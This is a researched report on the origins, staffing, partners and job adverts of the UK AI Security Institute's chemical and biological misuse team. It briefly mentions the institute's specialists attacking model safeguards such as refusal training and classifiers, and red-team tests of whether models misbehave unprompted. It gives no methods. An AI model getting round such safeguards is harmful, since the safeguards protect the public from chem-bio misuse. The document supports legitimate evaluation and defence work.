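# The UK AI Security Institute's Chemical and Biological Misuse Team: How It Was Formed and Staffed

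## From the Frontier AI Taskforce to a chemical and biological workstream, 2023 to 2024

The Chem-Bio team is a research group inside the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence. The team studies whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and whether technical measures could prevent it. AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that employs its staff. A 2026 AISI job advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, describes a team of machine-learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and biosecurity experts. In June 2023, the whole department had one frontier AI researcher. Progress reports, contract notices and job adverts record most of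 the steps in between.

Some terms recur throughout those documents. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. When the UK government defined the term in October 2023, it had mainly large language models in mind, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or help a person do. DSIT noted in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that it is not a pass/fail test. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, beyond what they could do without it. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found adds little, so the AI Safety Institute's approach to evaluations (2024) measured uplift against existing tools such as internet search. A safeguard is a measure that makes a model harder to misuse, such as training it to refuse certain requests.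 Dual use describes knowledge or tools that can serve both good and harmful ends, including much of microbiology.

The team has gone by several names. Official documents of early 2024 used only the phrase "chemical and biological capabilities", under the heading Misuse. "Chem-Bio" followed in May 2024, and the AI Security Institute still filed blog posts under that label in October 2026. Recruiters sometimes reversed the order. The AI Safety Institute's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2024) advertised work on "Narrow AI Tools for Bio-Chem", and its *Technical Lead, Biological and Chemical Models* advertised a post in a "Bio-Chem work stream". AISI uses "workstream" for a research team, or part of one, with its own lead and work plan. The shorthand "CB" appears in DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, a 2024 procurement notice, and in the 2026 advert. All these labels cover the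 same subject, and nothing in the documents suggests separate groups.

### The Taskforce and its first partners

AISI began as a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. Ian Hogarth became its chair in June. On 7 September ministers changed its name from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce. They told Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security.

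Hogarth published the first progress report the same day. In it, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave two examples of how more capable models might add to existing dangers: models that write software better could increase cyber threats, and models that become better at modelling biology "could escalate biosecurity threats". The Taskforce did not, however, list biology among the skills of its first announced hires. In June its only researcher had been Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience in frontier AI and worked in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. Within 11 weeks colleagues had arrived from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and two AI safety centres, and Yarin Gal, who leads a machine-learning group at Oxford, had agreed to become research director.

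Hogarth tracked progress by adding up the team's years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three in June to 50 in September, 150 at the end of October and 168 in January 2024. This was a sensible measure for a body that feared it could not hire AI researchers at all, but it left out other kinds of expertise. Hiring a virologist with 20 years in the laboratory and none in AI would not have changed the total.

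The advisory board had a similar slant. Three of its seven initial members came from the national security community: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers. The only medical member, the general practitioner Helen Stokes-Lampard, was there to advise on front-line uses of AI. The Taskforce therefore had senior links to the security agencies before it announced that any biologists had joined.

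The Frontier AI Taskforce's (2023) second progress report, issued on 30 October, mentioned biological expertise among its partner organisations, not among the people it welcomed by name. The Taskforce had 11 partners by then, which it described as expert in risks "across biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour". The people named were Jade Leung, who had led work on AI governance at OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI. Hogarth also called persuading leading AI researchers to join government the hardest challenge so far, partly because the Taskforce could not match industry pay.

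Gryphon Scientific, an American research and consulting company, is the partner whose biological work is best documented. It was to identify the potential of language models to drive rapid progress in the life sciences, according to a government announcement reprinted in *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (Dean, 2023). Faculty, a British company, took on the related question of how much such models could help a novice with bad intentions. The government's contracts register, Contracts Finder (2023), lists Gryphon's contract at £52,776, running from 21 September to 20 November 2023, a period that included the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The contract was small, enough to fund a short study but not a standing programme.

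Gryphon brought experience that the Taskforce had not advertised among its own staff. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023), Casagrande, Gryphon's executive chair, told a US Senate forum that the company had worked with developers of language models since February 2023, using staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. He did not mention the Taskforce, so the statement does not show which of these staff worked for the British government.

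The role of RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, is less clear. The first progress report named two of its researchers, Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton, as people the Taskforce would engage with in assessing risks just beyond the frontier. The second listed RAND as a partner. Neither described a specific task for RAND in biology. The case for counting RAND as a source of biosecurity expertise rests on Mouton's work elsewhere. *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a red-team study, an exercise in which people play the attacker, and Casagrande described a joint study of this type by RAND and Gryphon. The Taskforce had access to people with the right knowledge, but the progress reports do not record what, if anything, RAND delivered to it on biology.

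### What passed to the new institute

On 2 November 2023, at the end of the summit, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth stayed on as chair and the advisory board moved with him, as the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirmed. The research team became the institute's initial core and continued its safety research and evaluations there. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that two other parts of the Taskforce's mission, finding uses for AI in public services and building up the country's own AI capacity, remained in DSIT as policy functions. The institute was also part of DSIT, but it had a narrower job than the Taskforce, and its first priority was testing models for dangerous capabilities.

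In its founding paper for the institute, DSIT listed four likely priorities for early evaluations: dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control. Biology and chemistry came under dual-use capabilities, alongside cybercrime, persuasion, large-scale disinformation and weapons acquisition. DSIT expected the evaluations to "draw heavily from relevant expertise inside and outside of government", which left room for both staff and contractors. It also put narrow AI systems with high potential for harm within the institute's scope, which covers biological or chemical models built for a single scientific task, such as protein design.

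The founding paper also contains the main argument for doing such work inside government. DSIT observed that companies test their own models to no common standard and that outsiders cannot verify the results. It also held that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require access to very sensitive knowledge. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Technology Secretary Donelan (2023) added that such tests could have legal consequences for private actors.

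Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Gryphon, a private company, had spent most of 2023 testing language models for biological misuse for their developers, and the Taskforce was by then one of its customers. The argument better suits tests that depend on classified knowledge of particular threats. AISI's later practice fits this narrower reading. In May 2024 it announced that it was working with government experts on the capabilities most relevant to national security, and that year it continued to buy more general biological evaluations on the open market.

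### A workstream by February 2024

*AI Safety Institute*, the third progress report (Hogarth, 2024), dated 5 February, three months after the launch, listed only two workstreams under Misuse: chemical and biological capabilities, and offensive cyber capabilities. Hogarth wrote that both carried risks of significant large-scale harm if left unchecked. The founding paper had grouped persuasion with them as a dual-use concern, but the report placed it under other headings. This was the first of the four progress reports to treat chemistry and biology as a workstream within the institute's structure.

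The choice also depended on who could do the work. In the approach to evaluations that it published four days later, the AI Safety Institute explained that its initial scope covered risks that were both significant and plausible, and areas where it had been able "to establish in-house capability or partner with those that have it". The Institute therefore had people to work on chemistry and biology by February 2024, but it did not specify in that document whether they were staff or partners.

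Contract notices show how much came from partners. DSIT hired Gryphon again from 15 January 2024, this time in AISI's name. In March it extended the contract by four weeks, to 8 April, and increased its dollar value by half. This brought the total to £392,486.78 (Contracts Finder, 2024), more than seven times the value of Gryphon's first commission. In the formal award notice, *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024), DSIT justified not holding a competition by stating that, for technical reasons, only Gryphon could supply the services. This is some evidence of a shortage of expertise, but weaker than it looks, because a department that wants to skip a tender has to cite a ground of this kind.

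A second American organisation, FutureHouse of San Francisco, received £235,084 for "tool-enabled bio evals", biological tests in which a model can use other software. The work ran from 5 February to 1 April 2024 (Contracts Finder, 2024). This contract and Gryphon's two added up to about £680,000 of outside work in a little over six months.

The AI Safety Institute published the results of its first full round of testing on 20 May 2024. In the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth announced that it had tested publicly available models in April in four areas, one of which was now called Chem-Bio. According to the institute's accompanying technical post, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, testers put more than 600 unpublished questions, written by experts, to five language models. The questions covered basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of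 laboratory work. The testers compared the models' answers with those of people who had doctorates or relevant work experience, and most of the models did about as well as these human experts.

The plans in that post matter more for how the team later developed. The April tests had measured how well models retrieved knowledge. AISI now wanted to test longer scientific planning and execution, and it was running human uplift studies as randomised controlled trials, which randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how they perform. Such trials require people who know how to design them, as well as the subject experts needed to write exam questions. The work was also becoming useful in diplomacy. At the Seoul summit that month, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without appropriate mitigations. Looking back on its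 first year, AISI noted that the negotiated text specifically named capabilities related to chemical and biological weapons.

The institute as a whole grew from one researcher in June 2023 to 23 technical researchers by 5 February 2024 and more than 30 by 20 May. In February Hogarth was aiming for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. None of the four progress reports breaks these figures down by workstream or gives the Chem-Bio team's founding date, first lead or size. The founding can only be placed between 2 November 2023, when biology was one item in a list of priorities, and 5 February 2024, when it was half of a two-part misuse programme.

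### Partners and in-house scientists

Biological expertise may have come first from partners and later from in-house scientists. The early recruits were AI specialists, and Gryphon was under contract within two weeks of the first progress report. The institute seems to have awarded the larger contracts of early 2024 because it did not yet have enough biologists of its own.

The AI Safety Institute reported, however, that before the Bletchley summit its in-house research team had tested a series of language models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Some biological evaluation was therefore going on inside government at the time of Gryphon's first contract. This does not show that a biologist was on the staff, because machine-learning researchers can run questions that somebody else has written, and AISI did not say who wrote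 them. It is also unclear whether the experts who wrote the 600 questions of April 2024 were employees, contractors or both.

In January 2024 the AI Safety Institute was advertising for people to build and lead teams on cyber misuse, loss of control and safeguards, but it had no equivalent vacancy for chemistry and biology. Somebody may already have held that post, or the institute may have chosen to rely on contractors for the time being. When it set out its workstreams in February, it named Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, as the lead for societal impacts but named nobody for chemistry and biology.

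Besides its partners and staff, the institute drew on the government's own specialists. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described AI researchers and national security officials working together on the institute's early tests for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. These officials could have supplied knowledge of threats that neither a consultancy nor a new recruit would have had.

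The first half of the inference is reasonably well supported, because the earliest biologists whom the public record connects with this work were at Gryphon. The second half needs amending, because in-house work overlapped with the contracts from the autumn of 2023 rather than replacing them. Later in 2024, when the workstream was already established and AISI was advertising for its own specialists in biological and chemical models, DSIT put a further £950,000 out to tender for help developing its chemical and biological evaluations.

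## The team's place in the AI Security Institute

The Chem-Bio team had existed for at least a year when ministers renamed the institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government wanted a name that reflected "serious AI risks with security implications". The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons as the first example of these risks, followed by cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

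Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", but he added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home office, the interior ministry, and dropped any focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that DSIT was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance. He had also instructed the institute to test models from any country, open or closed.

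Most of the criticism concerned what Kyle had dropped. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, warned that the narrower scope could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact said the change downgraded ethical considerations. Neither objected to work on chemical and biological weapons. By contrast, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted an institute that promoted the use of AI instead of "doubling down" on narrow risks.

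In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament that is the nearest thing to a government reply, Kyle (2025) argued that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is doubtful for the institute as a whole. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded it, had promised it would examine everything from social harms such as bias to the most extreme risks, and societal impacts were among its four original priorities for evaluation. The claim does hold up for chemistry and biology, because they had made up half of the misuse programme a year earlier.

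No public evidence shows that the renaming reorganised the Chem-Bio team. The Independent reported that the new criminal misuse team would tackle AI-assisted chemical weapons, which would have moved part of the Chem-Bio team's subject to the new team. But the government's announcement mentioned those weapons as a concern of the whole institute, and three months later AISI still listed criminal misuse and dual-use science as separate fields.

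The team did change how it described its purpose. In July 2024, the mission in AISI's *Research Engineer* (2024) was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. A year later it was to "advance the security science" of AI models. The second wording suits the new name, but the evaluations were much the same. The later description also included safeguards for specialised models. AISI was already interested in safeguards before the announcement, having published principles for evaluating them on 4 February.

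### The reporting line

AISI's *Workstream Lead, Chem Bio*, a July 2025 advert for someone to head the team, sets out the chain of command. Chem-Bio belonged to the Research Unit, which contains AISI's technical teams. The team's lead reported to the unit's Deputy Director and joined AISI's overall leadership team. AISI sat under DSIT.

According to AISI's October 2025 advert *Research scientist*, the Chem-Bio lead oversaw the technical work plan and would manage the new scientist directly. The advert also described a team from several disciplines, with more than one technical workstream and its own staff for strategy and delivery, which could mean either Chem-Bio or the whole Research Unit. Chem-Bio is more likely, because the team already had more than one workstream lead in 2024, and in July 2026 AISI advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* to plan work "across workstreams"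 alongside the team's own delivery staff.

The top of this reporting line has since changed. AISI's *About* page now lists two Research Directors, Chris Summerfield, who led the early work on societal impacts, and Pawan Mudigonda, formerly of Google DeepMind. Nate Burnikell, who used to run the research teams as Deputy Director, is now Chief Strategy Officer. Burnikell may well have managed the Chem-Bio lead in 2025, but no job advert names the Deputy Director. AISI has not published which Research Director the team now reports to.

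AISI's parent department, DSIT, has also changed. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged it with the business department and returned digital policy to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). Seven weeks later, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to a new one (Koopman, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, 2026).

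Official publications since then point to several possible parent departments for AISI. On 12 October, AISI, the culture department and the National Cyber Security Centre jointly issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The same day, the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the AI minister's speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November, the footer of AISI's website still placed it in DSIT, beneath its two directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). A website footer can easily be out of date, so this is weak evidence that AISI still belongs to any surviving part of DSIT.

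### What the parts of the team do

AISI has not published an organisation chart for Chem-Bio. Its adverts and papers describe several kinds of work, and the same people may do more than one.

In 2024 the team's core work was evaluating general-purpose models with question sets and uplift trials. It now also evaluates agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could rebuild three biological AI tools described in scientific papers. The agents were given training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor and either the full paper or only its abstract. The best agents matched selected functions of two tools, but none convincingly rebuilt the third and most complex.

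A second group works on specialised biological and chemical models. The 2025 lead post involved running a team that evaluated such models and developed benchmarks and technical safeguards for them. In a recent example, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of up to three billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins, then measured the cost of restoring the missing ability. Even for the largest model, it took less than $80 of computing time. A project like this needs engineers who can train large models from scratch, as well as people who know the differences between viral families. Writing exam questions for chatbots, the team's best-documented activity in early 2024, required much less of that engineering skill.

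It is harder to tell which part of AISI runs the studies with human participants. AISI mentioned randomised trials in the 2024 engineering advert, and by 2026 the team included behavioural research scientists, who would be the natural choice to design such trials. No public document describes a separate unit for this work or names anyone who runs it.

The team was planning its own engineering group by July 2024, when AISI wanted a senior engineer to develop "the overall Chem-Bio engineering team" and a second to build automated evaluations. The team still relies on central support, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues thank AISI's engineering team separately for technical help.

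The researchers work alongside delivery staff and colleagues who handle what AISI calls "exploitation", which means communicating results to the people who might act on them. The programme manager's job was to keep the research technically sound and on schedule, and AISI expressly left communication to the exploitation staff.

### Safeguards and red teams

Chem-Bio studies safeguards, but AISI also has specialists in breaking them. *Our Research Agenda*, which AISI published in May 2025, describes these specialists as a team called Safeguard Analysis. They attacked the safeguards that developers use to block harmful requests, including refusal training and classifiers, which are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They also worked with the risk teams, including the one for dual-use science, to identify the most dangerous routes for an attacker. The work divides naturally by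 expertise, since the safeguards specialists know how to get past a model's defences and the Chem-Bio scientists know which of the resulting answers would matter. The October 2025 advert fits this division, as the new scientist was to drive joint projects with the safeguards teams, such as an evaluation of how well biological and chemical classifiers withstand attack.

The boundary between Chem-Bio and Safeguard Analysis is not fixed. In its agenda, AISI assigned Safeguard Analysis to study data filtering as a protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but in October 2026 it filed its post about data filtering in protein models under Chem-Bio. AISI's *Blog* page puts most posts on safeguards under "Red Team", a label that also covers tests of whether models misbehave without being asked to. The red team seems to handle attacks on general-purpose models, while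 Chem-Bio handles safeguards that cannot be judged without biological knowledge. These labels are an imperfect guide because some of the "Red Team" posts are older than the agenda that called the team Safeguard Analysis.

The agenda gives far less information about Chem-Bio itself. AISI listed six areas of risk and gave five of them a section each, with methods and future objectives. The sixth, "Dual-use Science", got one sentence, about the misuse risks of AI systems that are highly capable at scientific tasks, and a footnote in which AISI declined to give details. AISI explained more generally that its work was too sensitive for it to publish its full methods and objectives. Chemistry and biology are also missing from the examples of research areas on its About page. Even so, two months after the agenda came out, AISI was advertising for someone to lead a Chem-Bio team of around 20.

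### Partners in government

The July 2026 advert named three government partners for the team's research: the Ministry of Defence, its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), and the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). UKHSA deals with infectious disease and with chemical and biological hazards. The programme manager would handle data-sharing arrangements, joint technical work and access to classified computing, but AISI did not specify which partners were involved in each.

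Kyle told the Commons committee in a letter that AISI and Dstl worked together to assess "the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI", which closely matches Chem-Bio's remit. The 14 February announcement had presented this partnership as still to come, but Kyle's letter described it as already under way, so the renaming probably did more to publicise the relationship than to create it.

In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, took the Dstl partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. Khlaaf also warned that superficial testing could approve systems that were not ready, and called for evaluation insulated from industry partnerships. The first concern does not fit Chem-Bio well, because the joint work Kyle described was assessment, not deployment. The second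 does apply, because the team works very closely with the developers it examines. The scientist AISI sought in October 2025 was to scrutinise developers' own safety assessments, but also to oversee the team's collaborations with those developers and serve as a biosecurity resource for them. However, AISI tests models before release through voluntary cooperation with the companies, so a team that kept its distance from them might have fewer models to test.

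### Who works there

The earliest description of the team's members dates from July 2024. AISI described the workstream leads, without naming them, as a biotechnology PhD with years in management consulting and venture capital, and a biosecurity expert. A senior research scientist had experience in machine learning and the team's subject matter. More junior staff were scientists, research engineers and delivery leads, some of whom managed outside contractors who wrote test questions and tasks.

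The only public headcount, "around 20 people", comes from an advert for a workstream lead. A job site's copy of the advert is dated 7 July, with no year. The year must be 2025, because the advert uses AISI's new name and offers a base salary of £71,525, less than the £74,605 AISI was paying at the same level in July 2026. A later version, AISI's *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio*, offers the higher salary, so it probably dates from 2026. The rest of its text is almost identical, including "around 20 people", and AISI may have copied the figure without updating it. The figure is therefore good evidence only for mid-2025.

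AISI changed one word between the two versions, first wanting someone to "lead" the team and later someone to "co-lead" it. By then the team had a lead. The October 2025 advert lists Sophie Rose as Chem-Bio Workstream Lead, and she is the only person named in that role in any of these documents. AISI most likely wanted a second lead for specialised models to work alongside her, which would restore the shared leadership of 2024. Whether it filled the post is not public.

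In 2025 AISI described the 20 as machine-learning engineers, biologists and chemists who work with machine learning, and government experts. Its job advert *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, open for applications in August 2026, had a longer list that added behavioural scientists, "long-standing CB policy specialists" and generalists. The advert listed virologists and bacteriologists instead of biologists in general, and no other laboratory scientists. It did not mention chemists, though some may be included under another heading.

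Some individual names come from research papers. The two blog posts that AISI labelled Chem-Bio, both dated 26 October 2026, correspond to the protein-filtering and coding-agent papers. The protein-filtering paper lists 12 authors and the coding-agent paper 11, with seven on each giving AISI as their affiliation. Rose and Giles Harper-Donnelly appear on both, so the papers name 12 different people from AISI. Felix Jackson was a joint senior author of the protein-filtering paper, and Jake Pencharz was one of the coding-agent paper. Senior authors have often supervised the research, but neither paper gives Jackson's or Pencharz's job title.

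These 12 people are not a reliable staff list. They gave their institute but not their team, so some may belong to engineering or another research group. Policy and delivery staff rarely appear as authors, nor do scientists whose results are too sensitive to publish. An author list also doesn't show when people joined, and it omits anyone who left before the work began. The papers do show that, three years after the Taskforce hired Gryphon, the team still does some of its biology with outside specialists, who now share the authorship. Four of the coding-agent paper's authors, including two of its three joint first authors, work for SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, and the protein paper's lead author is affiliated with both SecureBio and Oxford.

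## The scientists, engineers and security specialists the team has sought

A job advert is good evidence that AISI wanted to fill a post and of what the work involved, but not that anyone took the job. In about May 2026 a job site reposted AISI's advert for a *Senior Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio*, to head the team's engineers, and in September the institute advertised a very similar post, *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio*. It may have failed to fill the job the first time, or it may have appointed someone who soon left.

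Several adverts from 2024 and 2025 seem to survive only as copies on job boards, which can leave out dates, headings and whole sentences. In one copy of the AI Safety Institute's 2024 advert for work on specialised AI tools, the institute encouraged researchers who combined machine learning with protein design, microbiology or virology to apply, but another copy lacks that line. The advert for a human behaviour researcher is undated but uses the institute's old name, so it was probably written before 14 February 2025, when the name changed. AISI's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models* uses the new name and dates from around April 2025.

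The adverts also include both firm requirements and preferences. AISI told candidates for *Research Engineer-Scientist (Mitigations)*, a post on safeguards, that they might not need to meet every criterion, and repeated this in *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*, online from May to October 2026. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, still open in November 2026, is for people who find no suitable vacancy.

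| When advertised | Post | Main duties | Background sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Scientist or engineer, specialised AI tools | Test protein-design tools and other biological models; host and fine-tune them | Doctorate or equivalent in a field such as computational biochemistry or machine learning |
| July 2024 | Research engineer (two posts expected) | Build automated evaluations; develop the engineering team | About four to six years of engineering; extensive Python |
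| About January 2025 | Technical lead, biological and chemical models | Lead work on evaluations, benchmarks and safeguards for specialised models | AI for engineering biology; laboratory methods for checking protein predictions; biosecurity |
| About February 2025 | Human behaviour researcher | Run online studies and laboratory trials of AI assistance | Behavioural science or a related field; randomised trials; statistics |
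| About April 2025 | Scientist or engineer, biological and chemical models | Deploy and evaluate models for protein design and structure prediction | Machine learning; protein or genomic models |
| July 2025, and probably again in 2026 | Workstream lead | Set strategy, hire, and lead research on specialised models | Leading research on AI and biological or chemical security |
| October 2025 | Research scientist, thresholds and safeguards | Define capability thresholds; review developers' assessments | Biology, chemistry or machine learning; biosecurity or AI governance |
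| December 2025 | Safeguards researcher | Stress-test safeguards and help developers to strengthen them | Hands-on work with general-purpose AI systems and their safeguards |
| May 2026 | Senior engineering lead | Direct shared software; manage one to three engineers | Python; cloud infrastructure; leading engineers |
| May 2026 | Senior software engineer | Build systems for running evaluations and AI agents | Python; cloud infrastructure; AI software tools |
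| July 2026 | Technical programme manager | Turn research questions into plans; recommend what to start or stop | Managing technical research programmes |
| August 2026 | Virologist | Design biological evaluations and interpret the results | Doctorate or equivalent in virology, microbiology or a related field; risk assessment |
| August 2026 | Biological-models scientist | Test specialised models and their safeguards; compare predictions with experiments | Machine learning and computational biology |
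| September 2026 | Engineering lead | Lead the engineers; extend work on secure computers | Technical leadership; cloud infrastructure; work in a security context |
| Open in November 2026 | Expression of interest | Varies, from evaluations to threat modelling | Machine learning, life sciences, chemistry, security or engineering |

### Three posts and why the work needs them

Early in 2025 the AI Safety Institute sought a human behaviour researcher to run experiments on people who use AI models. The researcher would manage online panels, in which participants complete tasks on a website, and help design a randomised trial measuring how much a model improves performance at a laboratory task. They would also work on studies inside partner organisations, looking at whether a particular AI tool made research more successful. The duties included validating questionnaires and spotting participants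 who cheated or made little effort. Experience in the natural sciences was a bonus, not a requirement.

Testing the model alone does not measure uplift, though it would be cheaper. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave some novices access to language models and others only the internet, then compared their performance on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so testing only the models would often have overestimated what these novices could do with them.

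Computer tasks also leave out laboratory work, where much of the difficulty lies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of how language models affect novices' work in dual-use synthetic biology. The few earlier hands-on studies were either short or had at most ten participants. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research on AI help with actual weapons could breach national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks such as culturing low-risk bacteria. A behavioural scientist running such a trial needs a biologist to judge how closely the harmless task resembles the dangerous one.

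In the human behaviour advert, the institute placed the post in a "human behavioural research team" within Chem-Bio, under an unnamed human studies lead. Later adverts mention behavioural research scientists but no such team.

The virologist's job is largely to judge models' answers. AISI wanted someone who could tell where a model's outputs were "scientifically meaningful versus merely plausible-sounding". Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so a protocol can look professional but fail at a step that only an experienced virologist would question. Evaluators who give credit for such a protocol overstate the risk. They can also understate it if their marking scheme expects the textbook method and rejects an unusual one that would work. AISI therefore asked the virologist to help choose scoring rubrics and expert review processes, and to explain the risk of false positives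 and false negatives in the results.

Candidates for the post needed to have worked in depth on viruses, bacteria or other pathogens, including those that attack crops and livestock. They also had to understand tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn by doing and rarely write down, because it often determines whether a theoretical risk is real. They did not need to be machine-learning researchers. AISI had already listed virologists among the team's members in December 2025.

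The thresholds scientist would decide what the results mean for policy. A threshold is a level of capability at which a model would present a significantly higher risk. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives two examples, one about people of low or moderate skill obtaining medium-impact chemical or biological weapons, and the other about highly skilled people obtaining high-impact biological weapons. These thresholds are not test scores, so somebody has to decide which results, on which tests, would show that a model had crossed one. In October 2025 AISI wanted a scientist to do this and to keep the thresholds consistent with its own evaluations.

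The same scientist would consider which requests a language model should refuse and study how universities and companies use AI tools. The second task helps with the first, because a refusal rule that is too broad would obstruct ordinary microbiology. AISI also valued experience in forecasting or survey research, which is unusual for a laboratory scientist. Biological attacks are too rare to provide much data, so any threshold has to rest heavily on expert judgement, and this experience helps in collecting that judgement well.

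### From question sets to safeguards and shared software

In mid-2024 the institute mainly wanted people to build tests. The research engineers would develop automated question sets and longer tasks, while outside contractors wrote much of the content. AISI listed a comprehensive understanding of language models as "nice-to-have" and promised coaching to anyone who lacked it.

In early 2025 the team advertised for a technical lead to develop safeguards for specialised models, as well as evaluations and benchmarks. By December it was advertising a separate safeguards post, shared in practice with the AI Security Institute's Safeguards team, which Xander Davies then led. The institute wanted a researcher who had worked closely with general-purpose models and their safeguards, and who would review developers' safety cases, the arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough to release. The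 advert also listed research questions, including how well filtering a model's training data reduces harmful abilities without spoiling useful ones. About ten months later, the team's study of protein models, by Maiwald and colleagues, answered part of that question. The study does not show who got the job.

The team needs more engineering because it now tests agents that work for hours on a graphics processor, which require computing infrastructure that a list of questions does not. In 2026 AISI wanted a small engineering group to own the software shared by projects on general agents, science agents, and chemical and biological models. It said it was still building this group, although it had advertised two years earlier for someone to develop a Chem-Bio engineering team. Either the first attempt produced little, or the research outgrew it. The second advert for an engineering lead gave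 the post a wider role, including a say in the team's technical strategy alongside its workstream leads. According to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, applications closed on 19 September.

The institute has also become more willing to hire specialists who cover only one side of the subject. In 2024 its ideal candidate for work on specialised models had a doctorate in a field like computational biochemistry and applied experience of modern machine learning. The biological-models scientist of August 2026 still needed both machine learning and computational biology, though AISI no longer asked for a doctorate. But the virologist didn't have to do machine learning, and the software engineer didn't need to know biology as long as they could work with people who did. This probably reflects a larger team, since a group of five or six has little room for people who understand only half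 of the problem. AISI expected to "hugely scale" the team's evaluations and research over the following year.

### Chemists and biologists

None of the AISI posts in the table was specifically for a chemist. The titles of two 2025 posts mentioned chemical models, but the duties and skills were mostly about proteins. The AI Safety Institute wanted its technical lead to understand experimental methods used in protein biochemistry, such as yeast display and cryo-electron microscopy. For the April 2025 post, its successor, the AI Security Institute, wanted experience with protein or genomic models and listed a background in "biology or chemistry" as desirable. By August 2026 the nearest equivalent post covered only biological models.

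AISI has mentioned chemists in only some of its descriptions of the team. It included them in its advert for a workstream lead, but left them out of the list of professions it used from December 2025 to September 2026. In the expression of interest, AISI described a team that combines expertise in chemistry, biology and machine learning, and it invited chemists, computational chemists and specialists in cheminformatics, the use of software to analyse chemical structures and data.

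The adverts indicate that the institute has put more of its public recruitment effort into biology since 2024, but they do not establish that the team lacks chemists. It may have chemists whom AISI lists under machine learning or policy, and a team that already had enough chemists would have no reason to advertise for more. Government partners such as Dstl could also supply some of the chemistry knowledge.

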